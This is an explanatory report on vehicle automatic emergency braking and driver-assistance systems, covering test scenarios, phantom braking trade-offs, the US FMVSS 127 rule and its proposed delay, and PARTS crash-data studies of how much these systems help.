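A vehicle in the same lane is a fairly easy case because it is already in the car's path, while a pedestrian about to cross is harder. Test engineers set the difficulty by choosing where on the car's front the dummy would be hit, expressed as a percentage of the car's width. Seiniger explains that a lower percentage makes the test harder, because the dummy starts later and spends less time in front of the vehicle.

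In a 25% test, a dummy walking at 5 km/h enters the path of a 1.8 m wide car only about 0.3 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 60 km/h cannot wait that long, because it has to start braking 1.09 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is still about 1.1 m outside its path. A person on foot can stop within about 1 m, so the pedestrian may still be about to stop at the kerb when the system has to brake. To avoid braking for people who would have stopped, Esquer and colleagues let their simulated system act only once a pedestrian was within 1 m of the car's path.

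Running pedestrians leave less time to react. In the same simulations, when someone ran at 8 km/h into the middle of the car's front, steering could not avoid the collision at any speed, and braking could avoid it only up to 40 km/h. Seiniger's test scenarios also include a child who walks out from behind parked cars, where the sensors have no clear view until late. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* summarises a 2019 study by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, which applied theoretical braking systems to American pedestrian crashes. The systems avoided a larger share of the crashes when they responded faster and began braking earlier.

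Darkness makes detection harder because a camera needs light to pick out a person. The original UN regulation required pedestrian detection systems to meet its performance standard only in daylight, defined as at least 2,000 lux. In the United States, 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), in which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explained its new rule. The American pedestrian tests include darkness of 0.2 lux or less, about the light of a full moon, with both low-beam and high-beam headlights. Germany proposed work on night-time pedestrian detection for the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). The UN group revising those rules plans a draft for January 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal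 group status report to GRVA*.

With crossing vehicles, the software has to predict whether both vehicles will be in the same place at the same time. If another car is crossing at 36 km/h and the collision is 1.5 seconds away, a 10% error in its estimated speed shifts its predicted position by 1.5 m, which can be the difference between a crash and a near miss.

Radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped vehicle from other stationary objects. A moving vehicle stands out because its speed differs from that of its surroundings, but a stopped van has the same closing speed as the signs, barriers and bridges behind it. On a bend, a car parked beside the road may also be straight ahead for a moment, even though it isn't in the moving car's path. Designers can reduce false braking by requiring clearer evidence before the system brakes hard for a stationary object, but the system may then brake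 too late for a stopped van, or not at all.

### Adding to the driver's braking, and cancelling the car's

Many drivers brake too gently in an emergency. Brake assist adds force to the driver's own braking. Early versions inferred an emergency from how hard and fast the driver pressed the pedal, but many drivers did not press it hard or fast enough. In an NHTSA test, only 28% of drivers triggered brake assist, even after a demonstration. Brake assist shortened their stops by an average of 1.43 feet (44 cm), not much more than the statistical uncertainty, although it shortened two drivers' stops by more than 10 feet. The researchers suggested that versions less dependent on the driver might do better.

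Current systems can use the forward sensors instead. They calculate the required deceleration, compare it with the driver's braking and make up the difference. The American standard tests this at speeds of up to 100 km/h, with the test driver pressing the pedal about one second after the warning. Braking also makes the driver's intention much clearer, so the system can add force with less risk of interfering.

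The UN regulation also requires emergency braking systems to let drivers interrupt the braking with any positive action that shows they are aware of the emergency. Its examples are pressing the accelerator right down (kick-down) and using the indicator, and it also mentions steering. Each manufacturer gives the approval authorities its own list of such actions, so the same movement may cancel the braking in one car and not in another. If the braking system has an off switch, turning it off must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts.

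Each of these actions is ambiguous. A driver who steers slightly may be starting to swerve or just drifting, and a driver who floors the accelerator may have meant to brake. The German Road Safety Council argued in a statement on trucks and buses that slight steering movements or the indicator should cancel emergency braking only at low speeds in towns, if at all (DVR's *Notbremsassistenten in Güterkraftfahrzeugen und Omnibussen* (2021)). Germany's 2025 proposal to the UN also covered emergency braking in connection with pedal errors.

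Drivers cannot always use an override in time. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), Paula, Bauder and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator built from a Volkswagen Golf. While partial automation was driving, the emergency system braked for no reason. Twenty-five of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although the researchers had given half of the participants the kind of explanation found in a car manual. To override the system, drivers must first work out that the braking is a mistake and then press the accelerator, which is the opposite of what they have practised for emergencies.

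### Stability control and emergency steering

Electronic stability control also brakes without the driver pressing the pedal, and it can brake one wheel at a time, which a driver cannot do with a single pedal. The system compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is heading. According to *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts*, if the difference exceeds a threshold, the system brakes selected wheels and changes the engine's torque to bring the two directions closer together.

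At moderate speeds, the rate at which a car should turn is roughly its speed multiplied by the angle of the front wheels, divided by the distance between the axles. A car travelling at 50 km/h with its front wheels turned by 3 degrees and its axles 2.7 m apart should turn about 15 degrees a second. If a gyroscope measures only 8 degrees a second on a snowy left-hand bend, the front tyres are sliding and the car is running wide. Braking the left rear wheel helps pull the car into the bend. If the rear slides out instead, braking the right front wheel helps straighten the car.

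Stability control probably surprises drivers so seldom because it brings the car's movement closer to the direction they have already chosen. It measures the steering angle and the car's rotation, and does not need to predict whether a pedestrian will stop or a van will pull away. The driver may notice a vibration or a loss of power, but rarely has a reason to resist. Because the system follows the driver's steering, it offers little help to a driver who is drunk or inattentive and does not steer away from a tree.

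*Steering and evasion assist* (2012) distinguishes driver-initiated, corrective and automatic emergency steering. In a driver-initiated system, the driver begins to swerve and the car sharpens the turn by adding steering force or by braking individual wheels, much as stability control does. An automatic system starts the swerve itself, while the driver's hands are on the wheel and may be holding it straight.

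Hesse, Schieben and colleagues tested automatic steering in three experiments at the German Aerospace Center (*Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*). An obstacle appeared so late that the driver could avoid it only by steering. All 40 drivers without assistance hit it. The researchers also triggered the steering when there was no obstacle, and counted a driver as in control if the car moved less than 0.85 m sideways.

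| Setting | Driver's influence during the swerve | Collisions avoided | False activations controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Driver can resist at the wheel | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track, 50 km/h (false activation at 30 km/h) | Driver can resist at the wheel | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track, same speeds | Car ignores the driver's steering for 0.5 s | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
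| Simulator, 100 km/h | Car ignores the driver until they countersteer by more than 22° | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Many drivers gripped the wheel or steered against the automatic swerve, which stopped it from working. Disconnecting the steering wheel from the front wheels solved this but left drivers unable to correct the system's mistakes. In the last experiment, drivers could regain control by countersteering. All of them did so during false activations, but only after about 0.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, even reacting within half a second was too slow to keep the car within the limit. In the first experiment, a tug on the wheel in the direction of the coming swerve helped somewhat. Six of the ten drivers who felt it controlled the false activation, compared with one of the ten who heard a beep.

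A gentler intervention may avoid part of this conflict. In *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, Purucker, Neukum and Schneider (2015) reduced collisions by using brief steering forces to push a simulated car away from obstacles that suddenly entered its path from the side of an urban road.

Drivers also react differently when the car is already steering itself. In *Do you trust me?*, a car in conditional automation swerved around a box in the road. Only 11 participants reached for the controls, and two of them intervened. The swerve began about 1.5 seconds away from the box, about the same notice as in the German experiments. A likely reason for the different reaction is that these drivers were not steering, so the swerve did not conflict with anything they were doing.

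## False activations, missed hazards and the US braking standard

An emergency-braking system may brake when no collision is imminent (a false activation, or "phantom braking"), or it may fail to brake when one is. Engineers choose how much evidence the system needs before it brakes hard. If they require less evidence, the system brakes earlier and misses fewer hazards, but it also brakes more often when it does not need to. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with any given set of sensors, engineers have to trade one against the other.

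### Why most activations could be false

Real emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it brakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system judges 100 million situations and one in a million is a real emergency. It brakes in 99 of the 100 emergencies, but also in one of every 100,000 harmless situations, which adds about 1,000 false activations. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 activations, or 9%, are justified.

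Detecting the one remaining emergency would barely change the share of activations that are justified. Engineers would have to cut the false activation rate to about one in a million for half of all activations to be justified.

The next table applies three thresholds to the same 100 million situations, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught, of 100 | False activations | Share of activations justified |
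|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Medium | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Low | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

Going from the medium threshold to the low one catches four more emergencies but adds 900 false activations, or 225 for each extra emergency caught. The low threshold could still be the better choice, because a low share of justified activations does not by itself make a system dangerous. If each extra emergency caught prevents a crash, and the crashes caused by false activations are equally serious, lowering the threshold prevents more crashes than it causes as long as fewer than one in 225 of the added false activations causes a crash.

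At the low threshold, false activations are more frequent than real emergencies, which affects what drivers think of the system. If the car judges one situation every 100 m, a driver who covers 15,000 km a year will experience a false activation once or twice a year and a real emergency about once in seven years. Drivers notice every false activation, but they may never learn of a missed hazard if they braked in time themselves. Complaints are therefore a better guide to false activations than to missed hazards.

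### Phantom braking and the car behind

When a car brakes hard on an open road, the driver has to decide whether it has detected a real hazard. Most drivers in the simulator experiment by Paula and colleagues failed to override a false activation.

False activations often have ordinary causes. Truckers have told US regulators that overpass shadows or guardrails on bends had set off their brakes, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. Carmakers warned NHTSA that the front of a roof-mounted kayak or ski rack could trigger the brakes, and Toyota added that a misaligned sensor could too (NHTSA, 2024).

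The driver behind has even less information. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, one second (22 m) apart, and the one in front brakes at 9 m/s² until it stops. If the following car can brake equally hard, its driver must respond within one second to avoid a collision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a real surprise, hits the car in front at a closing speed of about 49 km/h.

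If the system corrects its mistake after half a second, a car braking at the same rate loses only 16 km/h. After 1.5 seconds, the following driver still has almost 17 m of space and needs to brake only gently. A system that makes brief mistakes may therefore do less harm than one that makes fewer mistakes but brings the car to a stop.

Some Freightliner trucks stopped completely in the travel lane. Land Line reports that an NHTSA investigation opened in May 2023 covers 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road and was still active in late November 2026. Another truck maker, Paccar, recently issued a recall involving its emergency brakes.

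Cars have had similar problems. NHTSA says it has carried out several defect investigations into false activations, and that carmakers have recalled vehicles because unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end collision. The problem is real, but nobody knows how common it is because there is no reliable count of false activations per kilometre.

### What the American standard requires

The carmakers' voluntary agreement of 2016 covered only low speeds, but most deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 40 km/h. NHTSA gave this as a reason for a binding rule, whose text is attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025). The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries.

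Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It covers cars, vans, pickups and other vehicles up to 4,536 kg. In all the following tests, listed in the eCFR, the vehicle must warn the driver and must not touch the target.

| Hazard | Car's speed | Light | Does the test driver brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
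| Stationary vehicle | 10–80 km/h | Day | No |
| Stationary vehicle | 70–100 km/h | Day | Yes |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | Day | No |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Day | Yes |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Day | Tested both ways |
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark (25% version in daylight only) | No |
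| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day | No |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day | No |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark | No |
| Adult walking along the road ahead | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark | No |

The top speed of 100 km/h applies only when the driver also brakes. In the test, a robot presses the pedal hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, and the system must add any further braking needed. Shepardson (2025), in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, reports the carmakers' objection that stopping from 62 mph (100 km/h) is unrealistic, but does not mention the driver's braking.

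Emergency braking must also operate at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, though no track test reaches those speeds. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define an "imminent" collision and what it means for a system to "operate". NHTSA declined, which leaves carmakers considerable freedom in how their systems behave at motorway speeds.

Two tests check for false activations, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. Such plates can give a strong radar echo. In the other, the car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 m apart, which leaves more than a metre on each side. The system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. This still allows light braking, and a car slowing at just under the limit would lose almost 9 km/h in one second.

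These tests can catch a system that regularly brakes for steel plates or parked cars, but they cannot measure rare mistakes. A system that completes 100 runs without a false activation could still, by a standard statistical rule, have a false activation rate of up to 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an error, and the result would apply only to that scene. NHTSA accepts that its two tests are not comprehensive.

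The standard also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off, except in police vehicles. Manufacturers may let the system turn off when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive. Carmakers wanted a manual switch for racetracks, parades and roads that repeatedly cause false activations. NHTSA refused, so an American driver whose car keeps braking for the same guardrail may have no direct way to turn the system off.

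### Would the rule cause more phantom braking?

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker. The Alliance's head predicted that driving would become "unpredictable, erratic" under the rule in a letter to Congress, excerpted in the Alliance's *November 25, 2024 Press Release* (2024).

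Toyota gave the clearest explanation: to avoid contact at higher speeds, the system has to brake earlier, before other drivers' intentions are clear. It said this braking would seem unnatural and unpredictable to the car's own driver and to those nearby. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction after the car has begun to brake.

The physics partly supports Toyota's position. At 80 km/h the car has to start braking while its driver could still steer clear, so the system will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. How often this happens depends on how many drivers get within about 1.5 seconds of a slower vehicle before changing lanes. Toyota gave no figure, and drivers who wait that long might benefit from the braking.

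The Alliance's best-known figure is that the system has only 0.35 seconds to detect a child walking out from behind parked cars and start braking. It comes from a simulation of a car 1.57 m wide travelling at the test's top speed. The figure is easy to reproduce. The child becomes visible about 1 m to the side of the car and, at 5 km/h, takes 1.29 seconds to reach the middle of its front. Under the Alliance's assumptions about the brakes, the car must start slowing 0.94 seconds before it would hit the child, which leaves 0.35 seconds.

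With the car and the parked vehicles at the limits of their permitted positions, the time fell to 0.15 seconds, which the Alliance said no system could achieve. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed that the test was stricter than it had intended, and moved the parked cars farther away in November 2024. The same calculation now gives the narrow car about 0.6 seconds in the normal set-up, so the 0.35-second figure is out of date.

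The Alliance also argued that a driver following behind could not react within 0.35 seconds and would probably hit the braking car. But the time that driver has to react depends on the gap between the cars, not on the system's reaction time. If both cars brake equally hard, a driver two seconds behind has about two seconds to respond, whether the car in front took 0.35 seconds or a full second to detect the child.

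A shorter decision time can affect the rate of false activations because the system has fewer sensor readings to use. At 20 readings a second, it gets seven in 0.35 seconds and 12 in 0.6 seconds. With only seven, it is harder to distinguish a child who will keep walking from one who will stop at the kerb.

Carmakers have another reason to make their systems brake early: a car must pass every run. A car that avoids contact 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without contact. The Alliance said differences in road temperature alone could change stopping distances by 2.5 to 3 m or more. To allow for 3 m at 80 km/h, a system would have to brake about 0.14 seconds earlier. The carmakers asked for a pass mark such as five runs out of seven. NHTSA answered that other braking standards permit repeat runs because a human test driver presses the pedal, whereas in these tests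 either a robot presses it or it isn't pressed at all. That explains why the older standards are more lenient, but using a robot doesn't reduce the variation in sensors from run to run.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h in the test. NHTSA calculated that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and three serious pedestrian injuries each year, and one additional death. The change would help carmakers pass when a car narrowly fails to stop in time, but it would do very little about phantom braking. A car that may hit the target at 10 km/h can start braking only 0.4 m later than one that must stop short, a difference of about 0.02 seconds at 80 km/h.

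### NHTSA's case

NHTSA called the predicted harm "largely speculative" because the carmakers had not shown that false activations would become more common. The agency had no data of its own on how often they happen, so in its economic analysis it assumed the same rate under the new rule as in existing cars. It counted no added costs or reduced benefits from false activations.

This assumption favours the rule. NHTSA credited the rule with large benefits because existing systems on average perform much worse than the standard requires, but assumed that improving them would cause no additional false activations. Better sensors and software might achieve that, but lowering the threshold for braking would not. The agency also argued that any extra harm would be insignificant because most new cars already have emergency braking, but many of those cars do not yet brake early enough to meet the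 standard.

NHTSA's stronger argument is the size of the benefits, which it estimated at 17 to 21 times the costs. Even at the lower figure, extra false activations would have to do damage worth at least 16 times the cost of compliance to cancel out the net benefit. That leaves plenty of room for error, but it does not show that this standard strikes the best balance.

Hardware costs matter because more sensors can ease the trade-off between false activations and missed hazards. NHTSA assumed that 5% of new vehicles would need an additional radar and the rest would need only better software. Volkswagen thought detecting pedestrians in the dark might require infrared cameras. Members surveyed by the Alliance put the cost of upgrading current systems at $200 to $4,200 per vehicle, but the top figure includes laser scanners and head-up displays, which the rule does not require. NHTSA found that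 the benefits would still exceed the costs if half of new vehicles needed another radar.

The agency also relies on its power to order recalls. The Alliance considered it unfair to demand more sensitive systems and then recall cars for being too sensitive. It compared this to early airbags, which injured people because the rules required them to inflate so forcefully. NHTSA replied that the standard does not require a car to brake when there is no hazard, so a false activation would be the manufacturer's engineering failure.

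Recalls have an advantage over track tests, since millions of cars in daily use will encounter situations that no test engineer thought of. But recalls come after the harm has begun, and they can be slow. The Freightliner investigation still has no outcome after three and a half years.

In NHTSA's 2023 tests, a car that cost less than the market average avoided contact in all but three. Those three were among the five tests with a braking vehicle ahead, and in them the car hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. Comparing this model's false activations on the road with its competitors' could settle much of the argument, but neither side presented such figures. If it had no more than they did, the carmakers' main objection would look weak.

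### The proposal to move the deadline to 2031

NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests in November 2024, and the Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Trump administration reviews the rule, according to the National Law Review.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for carmakers from September 1, 2029 to September 1, 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency issues a final rule changing it, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound settled. FenderBender, a trade publication, also reported that the agency "has extended" the deadline, while CollisionWeek correctly called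 it a proposal.

The agency's main reason is that current systems still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to preliminary tests of 2025 models. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Land Line quotes the proposal's warning that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would make them illegal to sell.

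Two years earlier, NHTSA had been much more optimistic. It cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h on every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024. The two accounts are compatible because a stationary car is one of the easier targets, and the new concerns are about speed and darkness. Even in 2024, the Alliance cited the agency's own data to argue that no tested vehicle could avoid a pedestrian every time at 65 km/h in the dark.

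The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement. It would clarify how much test speeds may vary and set out how to check that a system detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, data it lacked when it dismissed the carmakers' concerns as speculative.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group's president, Cathy Chase, finds it hard to believe that carmakers could not comply within three years when 90% of new cars already have some form of the technology. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes systems designed only to meet the 2016 low-speed agreement. Chase also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to introduce driverless cars sooner, since they also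 depend on automatic braking.

Two insurers, Allstate and American Family, joined Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2024) in urging NHTSA to reject the Alliance's petition. Insurers pay for rear-end crashes whatever the cause, so they would have reason to object to the standard if they expected it to sharply increase phantom braking.

NHTSA's estimate gives a rough upper limit on the number of deaths that waiting would cause. If the rule saves 362 lives a year once every car on the road complies, two model years of cars that don't comply would mean about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of those cars. The real number should be lower, because some models will meet the standard early and others will come close.

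### Heavy trucks, Europe and the UN rules

The United States has no equivalent standard for heavy trucks. Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reports that the government planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026. In late November, Land Line still described it as scheduled for 2026.

The European Union has required emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, and braking for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. Its technical standard, UN Regulation No. 152, is more lenient than the American one about collisions in tests and about letting drivers switch the system off.

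Volkswagen used European data to argue for an off switch in the United States. Among more than 30,000 cars that met the UN rule and made over 12 million trips, only 0.2% had their emergency braking turned off more than ten times. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the US. The figures do suggest that few European drivers find phantom braking annoying enough to keep turning the system off, although the UN rule makes turning it off inconvenient. Drivers might use the switch more often in cars that brake early enough to pass the American tests.

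## What crash records show

Cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. The largest study behind that estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, and researchers using other methods have found similar figures. Nobody has shown convincingly that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that the same car's emergency systems already prevent.

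### Comparing cars with and without the system

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) used nine carmakers' records of the safety systems on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the PARTS partnership, matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash between 2016 and 2023.

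Police reports do not record how far each car had travelled before it crashed, or in what traffic. PARTS compensates for this with quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses a type of crash the system should not affect as a stand-in for time on the road. For emergency braking, that type of crash is being hit from behind. A car that spends twice as long in heavy traffic should be hit from behind about twice as often, with or without emergency braking.

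| Vehicles | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.42, an apparent reduction of 58%. That is too high, partly because cars with emergency braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After adjusting for the car's age and type, the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit and other differences, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

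The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it doesn't account for errors in the method's assumptions. Very few cars built since 2020 lack emergency braking, so PARTS had almost nothing to compare the newest cars with. Instead, it assumed that the downward trend in crashes among older cars without the system would have continued at the same rate.

The choice of control also matters, because phantom braking could cause a car to be hit from behind. If phantom braking made equipped cars 10% more likely to be hit, the control count would be too high, and a true reduction of 44% would look like 49%.

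PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) uses odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles to compare crash rates per mile driven. Cars with emergency braking were hit from behind no more often than cars without it, and possibly less often. NHTSA's *PARTS* overview page puts the reduction in front-to-rear crashes at 50% when measured by mileage and 48% when measured against control crashes.

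The mileage check is also some of the best available evidence on the harm from phantom braking. It suggests that false activations did not cause large numbers of rear-end crashes, at least among the small SUVs and pickups in the sample. It cannot show how often cars braked for nothing without being hit, and it provides little evidence about future systems that brake earlier to meet the American standard.

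### How much the emergency systems help

In November 2025, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* extended the analysis to injuries. The next table gives the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Lane departure warning alerts drivers when they drift out of their lane, but it does not steer the car.

| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
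|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning alone: leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping: leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
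| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring: leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

The 55% figure can include both crashes that emergency braking prevented and crashes that it only made milder. If a car brakes late and hits the vehicle ahead at 20 km/h instead of 50, the crash still happens but may no longer injure anyone, in which case it drops out of the injury count. PARTS could not separate the two.

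The reduction is smaller for crashes that cause serious or fatal injuries. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which emergency braking was not designed to handle. They make up about 1% of the front-to-rear crashes, and there were too few deaths to analyse separately.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the braking rather than the warning. An earlier PARTS analysis, described in MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2023), found a 16% reduction with forward collision warning alone and a 49% reduction when cars also had automatic braking. That fits with surprised drivers being slow to respond.

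Emergency braking has also improved. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction rose from 49% to 58%, although the November report is inconsistent about whether that increase is statistically significant.

The benefit was smaller in the dark, in bad weather, on bends and for older drivers, and it fell by about four percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds (450 kg) of vehicle weight. It was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry, though there were fewer of these crashes to analyse. Models that failed the government's braking tests on the track also did worse on the road.

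PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) also looks for weak spots by identifying crashes that involve an unusually large share of equipped cars. For emergency braking, these were again crashes with older drivers and crashes on bends, along with crashes on wintry roads. For pedestrian systems, they were crashes with people aged 15 to 19. These associations do not establish causes. For example, teenagers may move in ways the software predicts badly, or they may walk and cycle more in places where newer cars are common.

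The 9% reduction for pedestrians and cyclists is disappointing compared with the 49% reduction for vehicles, though pedestrians are harder to detect in time, especially at night. The newest cars had a larger estimated reduction than older ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Lane systems and the off switch

Lane departure warning alone made no significant difference in the PARTS data, and steering assistance helped only modestly. Other studies have been more favourable. Carrier Management (2017) reported on a study of lane systems by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found 11% fewer relevant crashes and 21% fewer with injuries. The study included sideswipes and head-on collisions, which PARTS left out because it could not tell which vehicle had left its lane. NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure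 crash, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 42%.

The results may be weak partly because many drivers turn lane systems off. The PARTS data show which systems each car was built with, but not whether they were on when it crashed. According to Auto Service World, IIHS researchers found that half of drivers now leave lane departure prevention on, up from 41% in earlier studies. If half of the drivers in the PARTS data had lane keeping on, and they were otherwise like the rest, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% for those using it.

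Being hit from behind is also a poorer control for crashes in which a car leaves the road than for the crashes emergency braking is meant to prevent. Cars tend to leave the road on fast rural roads and to be hit from behind in traffic, so a driver who moves from the city to the country may have more chances to run off the road and fewer to be rear-ended.

Police data also omit many minor crashes, which are never reported, and they don't include harmless false activations or near misses in which the system prevented a crash.

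### Does partial automation prevent more crashes?

The PARTS results showed no clear extra benefit from adding lane centring to lane keeping. But PARTS did not isolate partial automation, and most cars that have it also have emergency braking. To measure what partial automation adds, researchers have to compare cars that have both with cars that have only the emergency systems.

In 2021, HLDI, the insurers' data institute, examined claims for damage to other people's property. According to IIHS (2024), claims were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking, and neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation lowered them further. Among BMWs, claims were 13% lower with the emergency systems and 25% lower with adaptive cruise control as well. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction.

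BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. The extra reduction in the figures for these cars may therefore have nothing to do with cruise control.

Insurance claims also include car-park scrapes and other crashes that partial automation could hardly prevent. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes. She separated motorways and similar roads, where drivers mostly use partial automation, from roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where they seldom do. The table compares cars with partial automation to cars that had only the corresponding emergency or lane system.

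| Cars and type of crash | Where | Crash rate with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | Motorways | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
| Nissan, rear-end | Slow roads | 43% lower | 59% to 20% lower |
| Nissan, lane departure | Motorways | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Nissan, lane departure | Slow roads | 31% lower | 49% to 7% lower |
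| Nissan, lane departure | Motorways, in poor light | 43% lower | 65% to 6% lower |
| BMW, lane departure | Motorways | 11% lower | 32% lower to 17% higher |

Cars with the Nissan system crashed less often on motorways, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where few drivers would have had the system switched on. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference.

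Better headlights may explain part of the gap. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in poor light. Headlights are less likely to explain the gap in rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has its own lights. Buyers who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful drivers.

These results do not rule out a benefit from partial automation. Cicchino had each group's total mileage but could not split it by road type. If owners of the system drove more on motorways, their motorway crash rate would look too high and their rate on slow roads too low, which could hide a real benefit. The crash counts were also small, with only 69 motorway lane-departure crashes among Rogues with partial automation. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

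Drivers also often leave these systems off. In one field study that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Drivers never used Super Cruise, a hands-free system, in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it.

Even very good partial automation could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles and it prevented a third of these crashes while in use, total police-reported crashes would fall by about 1%. Automatic emergency braking would already have prevented some of those.

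A field study found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise, a partial automation system, on than when driving manually under similar conditions. But fewer hard stops do not necessarily mean fewer crashes, and a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk. The crash data so far support treating partial automation as what IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

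### Why crashes per mile can mislead

Tesla has published much more favourable figures. It compares crashes per mile when Autopilot, its partial automation system, is on with crashes per mile when only the car's active safety features are on. This comparison favours Autopilot because people use it mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads.

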